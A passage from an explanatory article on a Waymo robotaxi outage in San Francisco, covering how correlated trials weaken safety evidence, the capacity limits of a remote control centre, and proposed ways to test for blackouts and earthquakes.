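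Statisticians can adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials that share the same conditions and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 7,000 crossings share the same conditions and the correlation is 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten independent trials. The true correlation isn't public, but even a small one makes a large number of crossings much weaker evidence.

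A growing fleet can also pass a threshold without much warning. Suppose a control centre can answer 300 requests an hour, and each car sends an average of 0.3 requests an hour during a large outage. With 500 cars, the centre receives 150 requests an hour, and with 900 it receives 270, so it keeps up both times. With 1,500 cars, it receives 450 and falls behind. If the company had recorded only whether each outage caused a failure, two successes would have given it no reason to expect the third result. If it had recorded the number of requests per car, it could have calculated in advance that the limit was 1,000 cars.

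Waymo said that its confirmation requests had worked during smaller outages. Those outages may have given Waymo the numbers it needed to predict the backlog, even though they caused none themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Waymo made this calculation, which would have required thinking of the fleet as a single system. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

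After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests for confirmation, but it also gives the software more authority at those intersections, since a person will confirm fewer of its decisions. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence for the new arrangement only to the extent that cars made them without help. Waymo would need to check separately how safely the updated cars cross in cases where they would previously have requested confirmation.

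The company could also test the control centre without waiting for another outage. On an ordinary night, a tenth of the staff could answer all the requests while the others stood by to take over. Each person would have about ten times the usual load, and the company could measure how quickly delays grew. It would still have to simulate what happens when the requests come from cars that are blocking one another.

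Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads, knock out traffic lights and cut off mobile networks at the same time. Waymo could drive hundreds of millions more miles without meeting that combination, so it will have to decide what to test partly by asking people what could go wrong.
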